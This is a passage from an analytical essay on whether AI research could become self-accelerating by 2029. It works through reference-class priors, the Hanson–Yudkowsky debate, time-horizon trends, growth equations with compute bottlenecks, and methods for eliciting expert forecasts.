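By the same calculation, the probability of *N* + *k* failures in a row is 1 / (*N* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that *N* failures are followed by *k* more, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one success in the next *k* years:

P(success within *k* years) = *k* / (*N* + *k* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. The 70 years from then to 2026 count as 70 failures. The probability of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent, and in the next ten years it is 10/81, or 12 percent. By the end of 2029, the deadline for the capability step, it is 3/74, or 4 percent.

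Davidson points out that the rule is absurdly optimistic at first. It would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

He corrects this by choosing a more realistic probability for the first year. If that probability is 1 in *M*, the simplest version of his formula is:

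P(success within *k* years) = *k* / (*N* + *k* + *M* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case in which *M* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *M* was 300, which gives even odds of success within the first 299 years. The chance of success in the ten years after 2026 is then 10/379, or 2.6 percent, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule.

Under the formula, the 70 years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. These failures are too few to justify a much lower estimate for the next decade than the formula gives. Such an estimate would need a reason to think the problem was extraordinarily hard from the start.

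### Counting effort instead of years

A year in the 1960s, when few people worked on AI, counts as much in these formulas as 2026 does. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He set the probability of success per trial so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same answer as before. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11 percent a year over two decades, so each calendar year counted as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. This increases the number of past failures, but also the number of trials still to come. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 to 8 percent.

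He also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run as an attempt. To compare compute with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The requirement had halved between five and six times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated five doublings of compute as worth one doubling of research. This gave about a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and 15 percent once he allowed for the possibility that the relevant attempts began only recently, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. After weighing all three methods and a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

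Extending his method gives the following chances of success between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, assuming that total research grows by 11 percent a year and training compute grows fourfold a year from 2020 onward.

| What counts as a trial | First year 1 in 1,000 | First year 1 in 300 | First year 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 1% more total research | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
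| 1% more training compute | 1.6% | 3.6% | 5.6% |

The highest number is almost 20 times the lowest, though every cell uses the same history of failure. The bottom row also depends on spending. If the largest training runs stopped growing, there would be no new trials and the probability would fall to zero, which is too low because researchers would still have new ideas.

A reader of Epoch AI's 2022 explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the method useless because the "first trial" is not a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that nobody has to believe in literal trials to use the method. In his view, the formula spreads belief over how much time, research or compute success will take, and another formula with similar inputs would give similar results. This is a good defence of the formula, but the inputs are still largely guesses.

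The more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close AI systems are to the goal. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. In 2026, when AI systems complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, the same omission probably makes the estimates too low. They may also be too low because doing AI research is a narrower goal than doing every cognitive task.

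### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether any of this history applies to self-improving AI. Hanson argued that forecasters should rely on patterns that have held in many past cases. In his view, innovation consists mostly of small improvements by many people, who copy and trade with one another. Farming and industry transformed the world, but no single farm or factory outgrew everyone else. He expected another great acceleration eventually, and thought it too would be spread across much of the economy.

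Yudkowsky replied that the resemblance was superficial. In every case Hanson cited, human brains did the designing and stayed much the same while the tools improved. An AI system that redesigns itself changes the designer, so data from a period when the designer stayed much the same can't show what happens next.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer behind the mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built tools for knowledge work and used them to build better tools, explicitly hoping the gains would compound. The team was influential but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had sped up only a small part of the work, and that the hard thinking took as long as before. This is the same disagreement as about chips, and in this case Yudkowsky seems right. Engelbart's experience is good evidence about the effects of giving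 human researchers better tools, but weak evidence about the effects of replacing them.

But if Hanson's reference classes don't apply, a forecaster should only be less sure that change will be gradual, which isn't a reason to expect an explosion. Yudkowsky needed other arguments for that, and he drew some of them from precedents of his own, each a reference class with one case. One was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to the brains of apes led to civilisation. Another was the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died out until each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one successor, and then grew exponentially.

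Hanson's position is weak for a different reason, because his growth classes contain only two transitions and don't show what caused them. They also suggest that the economy might one day double every few months, which isn't the conclusion many sceptics want from an "outside view". He and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about how suddenly growth would accelerate, and whether one project could cause this alone, than about whether an enormous acceleration was possible.

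If Hanson is right, AI research should speed up gradually as AI systems take over more of the work at many companies at once, and the wider economy should speed up soon after. If Yudkowsky is right, progress could look fairly ordinary until AI systems do nearly all the work, and then one project could pull far ahead of the others before the economy had changed much.

Progress so far fits Hanson's picture better in some ways. It has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, and several companies have kept pace with one another. But Hanson expected broad ability to require a lot of separately built knowledge, while modern AI systems acquire it from a fairly simple general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. None of this tests the central question, because people still direct the research. In the chain, the dispute is mostly about the bottlenecks step and whether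 the patterns of human research still hold once people no longer do the research.

### From several classes to one starting estimate

No reference class is clearly the right one, so an analyst should use several, and choose them before working out what each implies. Otherwise it is too easy to keep only the classes that give the answer the analyst wants. For each class, the analyst should write down the most important difference from the case at hand and whether it probably raises or lowers the estimate.

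| Class | Step it informs | Starting point | Main difference from AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures since 1956 | Capability | 0.3% to 5.6% by the end of 2029 | Ignores how capable AI already is, so probably too low |
| Research productivity | Returns | Returns from 0.2 (seeds) to 5 (chips), against a threshold of 1 | Other products can't do the research themselves, and the units differ |
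| Sudden jumps | Bottlenecks and duration | 1% a decade for a jump of a century | The claim needs a far smaller jump, so much too low |
| Changes in world growth | Duration and the broader claim | 0.2% to 8% a decade | Only two cases, both slow and spread across the economy |
| Technologies that improved their successors | Partial automation | Steady growth for chips, with no acceleration | People still did the designing, so too low for full automation |

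The numbers in the table can't be multiplied, because some are yearly rates, others are levels, and none is conditional on the earlier steps of the chain. Before using one, the analyst has to adjust it to match the step's wording and deadline, and estimate what it would be if the earlier steps had happened. The reference classes also overlap. The Industrial Revolution affects both the growth figures and one of Davidson's limits on the first-year probability, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it seems.

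For the capability step, an analyst who finds all nine cells of the earlier table equally plausible can average them, which gives about 2 percent. The cells range from 0.3 to 5.6 percent, so direct measurements of what AI systems can do should move this estimate more readily than if every class had given 2 percent. Evidence 20 times as likely if the capability arrives by 2029 as if it doesn't would raise the estimate to about 29 percent, and the ends of the range to about 6 and 54 percent.

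## How trends and growth models bear on the acceleration step

The starting estimate of 2 percent for the capability step does not account for how close AI systems already are to doing AI research. The best-known measure of that distance is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

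### The time-horizon trend

Chan and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI systems will complete tasks that take experts several months by mid-2028. Many AI research projects take no longer than that. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative, and small changes to it change the result a lot.

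The table shows when the horizon would reach various lengths, assuming that the best system had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and that a year of work is 2,000 hours.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months of work | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |
| 1 year of work | End of 2027 | Spring 2030 |
| 5 years of work | Mid-2028 | Summer 2031 |

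The capability step has a deadline at the end of 2029. By then, AI reaches five-year tasks on the faster trend but only three-month tasks on the slower one. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both the trend and the length of tasks AI must be able to complete to do AI research.

Nobody can currently check whether the trend is holding. Ord points out that METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, and that METR says its present tests can't measure longer horizons. To measure them, somebody would have to write tasks that take weeks or months and pay skilled people to complete them, to find out how long each one takes. The extrapolation to three-month projects needs about five more doublings, all beyond the range of the tests.

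Ord also doubts that an extremely long horizon would mean as much as it seems to. The measure behaves rather like the average time a machine runs before it fails, so as a system's error rate approaches zero, its horizon approaches infinity. This shows only that the system is becoming perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test. METR's tasks are fairly routine professional work on a computer, and a system could master them and still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with new ideas.

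Cunningham and colleagues report that, on tests closer to AI research, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few of the complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that models with higher test scores don't always make people more productive.

The trend is still strong evidence for the capability step. If AI systems are going to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029, their time horizons almost have to be growing quickly in 2026. If they aren't, their time horizons could either grow quickly or plateau. An analyst who thinks the measured progress is 50 times as probable in the first case as in the second would raise an estimate of 2 percent to about 50 percent. A much higher ratio would be hard to defend from time horizons alone, because a system that can finish long tasks may still be unable to do research.

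### The growth equation

Whether progress accelerates once AI systems do the research is a separate question. Most attempts to answer it use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *L*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour. If labour rises by 1 percent, the flow of improvements rises by *λ* percent. The other exponent, *β*, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With labour fixed, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^*β*.

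Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ*/*β*, so this condition is equivalent to *r* being greater than 1. A doubling of research labour can sustain *r* doublings of software without the pace slowing. Under full automation, each doubling of software doubles the labour. If *r* is 1.4, the extra labour is enough for 1.4 more doublings, and progress accelerates.

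Chan and colleagues work through a case with figures from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Averaging the central estimates for three subfields of AI gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The pace has increased tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and they round up to nine doublings:

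4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

The 17-month estimate could be too long, because the calculation starts from today's pace. Handing the research to millions of AI researchers would probably raise the pace at once. If it tripled on the first day, research would reach the tenfold pace in four to five months.

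The 17 months could also be too short. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. One would expect output to less than double, since researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, and Ord describes the equation with *λ* no higher than 1. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months and requires software to become almost 4,000 times as good instead of 360.

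The result also depends directly on how long the first doubling takes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how quickly algorithms have become more efficient. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. For systems that play the video game Dota, efficiency doubled every 25 days. Almost half of all classes of algorithm, most of them outside AI, hardly improved over several decades. Eth and Davidson settled on about 6 months for language models. If the first doubling takes 6 months instead of 4.5, reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months. If it takes 8 months, reaching that pace takes 30.

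The definition of *r* varies between papers on this subject. Ord uses it for 1 + *λ* − *β*, the exponent of *A* in the second equation, rather than for *λ*/*β*. The threshold for acceleration is 1 under both definitions, but the values can differ. In the worked case both are about 1.39 because *β* is close to 1. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, *λ*/*β* is 1.4 and Ord's *r* is 1.2.

### From a range for *r* to a probability

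Chan and colleagues give Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* as 90 percent intervals, which leave a 5 percent chance that *r* is below the interval and a 5 percent chance that it is above. Calculating the probability that *r* is above 1 also requires the shape of the distribution. The table uses two common shapes. A normal distribution is symmetrical, while a lognormal distribution has a longer tail towards high values and never goes below zero, which suits a ratio like *r*.

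| 90% interval for *r* | *r* above 1, lognormal | *r* above 1, normal | *r* above 1.2, lognormal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 74% | 84% | 53% |
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 51% | 78% | 39% |
| 1.069 to 3.212 (language models) | 97% | 96% | 90% |

These percentages come from fitted curves, not from Ho and Whitfill. The central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 with language models the highest, offer a partial check. For language models, the lognormal curve's midpoint of 1.85 is close to their central estimate of 1.9, while the normal curve's 2.14 is too high. For the subfield with the widest interval, the lognormal midpoint is 1.01, below the lowest central estimate, so the 51 percent is probably too low and the right figure lies somewhere between 51 and 78 percent.

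These numbers all depend on the assumptions that AI systems have already taken over the research, that chips and data never run short, and that *r* keeps its value as software improves. None of them is therefore the probability of an intelligence explosion.

An *r* slightly above 1 would also make no practical difference. With *β* at 1.01 and *r* at 1.05, reaching a tenfold pace would take ten years and require software to become almost 10²⁰ times as good. Some other limit would stop the acceleration long before then. At an *r* of 1.2, the same acceleration takes about two and a half years, so the last column of the table is a better guide to whether anything dramatic would happen soon. Even with *r* below 1, the initial jump in the workforce could bring a temporary speed-up.

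The intervals also leave out the errors that worry Ho and Whitfill most. They measured research effort by counting published papers, so their figure for language models ignores work in neighbouring fields. For example, modern language models use a type of network connection that came largely from computer vision research. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

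They therefore tried a second measure for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget since 2022. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Compute takes about two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight:

*r* = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So *r* for language models is almost 1.9 if one counts papers and just under 1 if one counts OpenAI's inputs. The second figure may be too low because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which has probably grown more slowly. Even so, the 97 percent in the table is reliable only if papers are the right thing to count.

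Chan and colleagues list further reasons why *r* could be higher or lower. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. A better system might also be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. On the other hand, the estimates measure how efficiently developers *train* models, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they *run* them. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds at a hundred times that rate.

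### Compute as a bottleneck

Counting OpenAI's compute as an input raises a more serious problem. In a software intelligence explosion, research labour grows enormously while the stock of chips does not. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, 1 percent more labour adds only a third of a percent to the total research input. Ho and Whitfill conclude that one should then divide all their estimates of *r* by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

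With the lognormal curves, the correction lowers the probability that *r* is above 1 in the three subfields from 74, 51 and 97 percent to less than 1, 3 and 7 percent. Whether to make the correction therefore matters far more than the uncertainty within the intervals. A forecaster who averages the three subfields and gives the correction a 50 percent chance of being right gets a probability of about 39 percent. About 37 of those 39 points come from the case in which the correction is wrong, so the result depends heavily on how probable that case is.

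The correction rests on how labs divide their budgets today, and the division might be a poor guide once researchers are almost free. Compute and labour could turn out to be easier to substitute, if clever researchers can learn more from small experiments. They could also turn out to be harder to substitute. In that case there is a ceiling on how much researchers can achieve with a given number of chips. Economists often describe such a case with this formula, where *K* is compute, *F* is the total research input, and both inputs have equal weight:

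*F* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

When *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *F* cannot exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*). This limit is 32 for a *ρ* of −0.2, 4 for −0.5 and 2 for −1. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

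An initial 30-fold speed-up in software progress could still fall short of a threefold claim over a year, because it wouldn't last. Once research input reaches its ceiling, ideas keep getting harder to find. With *β* close to 1, as in Chan and colleagues' figures, software then improves by the same absolute amount each month. If it starts improving at 30 times the old pace, the software is about 56 times as good after a year. At the old pace, with a doubling every 4.5 months, that improvement would have taken 26 months.

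That calculation assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments that teach researchers what they need to know. Eth and Davidson think they might, because algorithms have become more efficient to train, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips and finish each one sooner. But Whitfill and Wu's negative result still applies if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labs can replace compute with labour by looking at how labs' choices changed with relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

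An experiment could be more informative than further statistical analysis. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also want to test how often an algorithm that works in a small training run works in a large one. The second test is expensive because it requires a large training run.

Growing compute may also have inflated the estimates of *r*. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have come from moving to larger training runs, and a fixed stock of chips would stop that growth in scale.

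### The time each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, so each improvement adds to the research effort immediately. In reality, developers have to design, train and test a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

In the worked case, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Doublings can still come that quickly, because a single round of improvement could bring several, and some rounds are much quicker than others. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. But Ord thinks the quick rounds affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. If nothing else changed, the improvements they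 could bring would soon run out.

He shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round. Since there is probably a shortest possible round, he expects progress to accelerate while AI systems replace people and rounds become shorter, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

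This pattern weakens claims of unlimited acceleration much more than modest ones. If software doubles every 4.5 months today and can't double in less than one month, the pace levels off at 4.5 times today's, which is still more than triple. If the shortest possible doubling time is two months, the pace levels off at 2.25 times today's.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different model. His "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback from AI to research divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. When it is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If the number is 1.4 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gains grow at most 1.4-fold every six months, so they take at least a year to double. Shortening the cycle can raise that limit, but adding researchers can't.

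In Burtsev's model, the self-amplifying phase also ends by itself if the strength of the feedback stays constant and the current approach to AI has a limit. Research becomes twice as hard each time the remaining distance to that limit halves. A reproduction number that starts at 1.5 therefore falls to 1, ending the phase, after AI covers a third of the remaining distance. Only stronger feedback or a new approach that raises the limit would extend the phase.

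Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Some of the easier targets have low ceilings, which is a related reason that growth spurts end. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, it can be made at most twice as efficient on that chip.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

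Everything so far concerns what happens after full automation. Progress could also start to accelerate while people still do part of the research, which is the partial-automation branch of the tree. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how close AI was to that point in mid-2026. In their model, progress accelerates without outside help if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

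- **The return to research:** the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments each grow about threefold a year, so this is about 1.
- **The response of research to capability:** how much research effort rises when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The response of capability to efficiency:** how much the score rises with better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5, from the relation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them.

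The first and third numbers multiply to 6.5, so the second has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. This is because one extra point requires algorithms to become roughly 15 percent more efficient. If ideas get harder to find at the rate implied by a return of 1, research effort also has to rise by about 15 percent to maintain the pace, and by more than that for progress to accelerate.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6, well short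 of 1.

The engineers' estimate is probably too high, but that doesn't necessarily make the conclusion safer, because the other inputs are just as uncertain and reasonable changes to them move the result in both directions.

| Change to the calculation | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
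| The fourfold gain applies to labour only, a third of research input | 15% | 3% |
| Half of the gain came with the last 4 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% for those points |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The second row matches the upper end of a METR survey, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The third row uses an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. The tenfold figure in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of development, and it alone is enough to put the loop past the threshold.

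The fourth row is invented, but it shows the main weakness of an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The response could already exceed 15 percent per point for the latest points while the average is still 9 percent.

Another way to estimate the response gives a lower number. If labs divide their money sensibly between people, experiments and AI labour, the response equals AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on two older studies. Even at 0.3, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for the response to reach the threshold. No lab publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues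 think it is still low compared with the shares for people and experiments.

The calculation also assumes that growth has been steady and that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute. If AI labour has recently made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, and progress has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent. Because so many of the inputs are weak, the result is best treated as moderate evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, and as weak evidence about 2028.

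The growth equation is a special case of the same condition. Under full automation, research labour rises in proportion to efficiency. If research needs only labour, the second and third numbers multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to a return to research above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, the borderline value. Their measure of research effort also includes compute for experiments, so on a fixed stock of chips their figures would put fully automated research below the threshold. These figures are less favourable to a software intelligence explosion than the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues report.

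Burtsev explains why watching the pace of progress is a poor substitute for the calculation. Just past the threshold, the feedback is too weak to tell apart from ordinary growth. Large investments in chips and staff can also produce very fast progress when the feedback is below the threshold. The shorter doubling time of METR's horizon since 2024 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

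He also points out that a single company may be the wrong unit. Two labs might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's published ideas, tools and departing staff. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A calculation based on one company's figures, such as the one with Anthropic's models, can miss this.

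### Three years of progress on a fixed stock of chips

The five-step claim measures progress by the Epoch index, which has risen with both software and compute, but the growth equation describes software alone. According to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the computing power for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. Together they multiply effective compute about 13-fold a year. The index rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, so this growth adds about 17 points a year.

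Three years' worth of progress is then about 51 points, or a 2,500-fold increase in effective compute. If the largest training runs stop growing, all of that increase has to come from software. Software usually improves threefold a year, so a 2,500-fold improvement would normally take seven years, and the claim requires it in twelve months. In Chan and colleagues' worked case, software is only about 360 times as good after 17 months.

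A developer could reduce the required improvement in software by moving chips from experiments to training. In 2024, about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, so in principle these could grow up to tenfold on the same chips. That would lower the requirement from 2,500-fold to 250-fold, which is still about five years' worth of progress, and it would leave the automated researchers with no compute for experiments.

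On these figures, software has to improve five to seven times as fast as usual for a full year for the index to rise by three years' worth of progress. An analyst who set the probabilities of the returns and bottlenecks steps by asking whether software progress would triple should therefore lower both.

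## Asking experts and forecasters

The growth models require several inputs that are matters of judgement, most importantly whether a fixed stock of chips would hold back millions of automated researchers. An analyst can ask experts or skilled forecasters about these inputs. The result depends on whom the analyst asks, how they word the questions, whether the respondents confer, and how the analyst combines the answers.

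### Whom to ask

AI researchers understand the technology, but few have any track record as forecasters. Superforecasters have excellent track records, mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved fairly soon, but many know little about AI. Nobody in either group has a track record on recursive self-improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about experts and AGI, and calls this the most important weakness of expert surveys.

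*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That makes it less likely that enthusiasts and campaigners dominated the sample, but it also means that most answers were quick impressions.

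The survey team ran another round in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 people and probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers see the newest systems first, though their employers' interests may influence their answers.

Experts' answers seem to depend a good deal on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A panel's median can therefore depend on its mix of the two. An analyst should recruit from both groups, add superforecasters and a few economists who study growth, and report each group separately.

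### What to ask

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the poll, 26.2 percent said recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4 percent expected it within two years. The poll defined it as a system that contributes to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. Respondents could reasonably say that such a system exists if they focused on "contributes", or that it doesn't if they focused on "little human help". The 26.2 percent may therefore reflect how respondents read the definition more than what they think AI can do.

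More careful wording doesn't remove the problem. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In the December 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The combined forecasts also put the full automation of AI researchers later than the automation of every task, although AI research is one of those tasks. The same survey can therefore support either an early or a late date for the capability step.

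Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. On the question about every task, respondents who named years gave even odds within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities gave even odds within 34. An analyst with a fixed deadline naturally asks for a probability, which tends to produce a more sceptical answer.

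The way a question is asked can greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. One version asked for a percentage, and another asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of improbable events. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. Some of that gap may come from the examples rather than the format. Estimates for recursive self-improvement are seldom that small, so the effect on them should be smaller, but an analyst who asks about a step that some people consider almost impossible should try both formats.

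A question can also measure something other than what its authors report. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI systems do years of research in days or weeks, outcompete any software engineer, write prize-worthy novels and develop cures for cancer. A critic replied that FRI had quite possibly misreported the result, because the question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made.

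An answer of 23 percent to that question is a forecast of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". Someone certain that 23 out of 100 will choose it would give that answer, and so would someone who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will and a 77 percent chance that none will. Only the second person believes there is a 23 percent chance that the panel will judge progress to have been rapid. FRI avoided this ambiguity in a 2026 question about AGI by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree it exists.

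### Whether they should confer

Experts who discuss a question can correct misunderstandings and share evidence, but they may defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. Structured methods try to limit this deference while keeping the benefits of discussion.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert answers again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of separate answers in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one,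 and about equal in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists or to unprecedented events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study with 272 experts. The experts rated 24 risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, and agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy because people may move towards the group's answer without having learned anything.

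In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make two private estimates with a discussion in between. For each probability, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess, because thinking about both ends first should reduce overconfidence. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts discuss why their answers differ, what evidence they have and how they understood the question. Each then gives a new estimate in private, and the facilitator averages these, so the experts don't have to agree. The protocol's developers tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency and found that discussion generally made the estimates more accurate. For claims about AI progress, the protocol's greatest advantage may be that experts can discover they have read a question differently.

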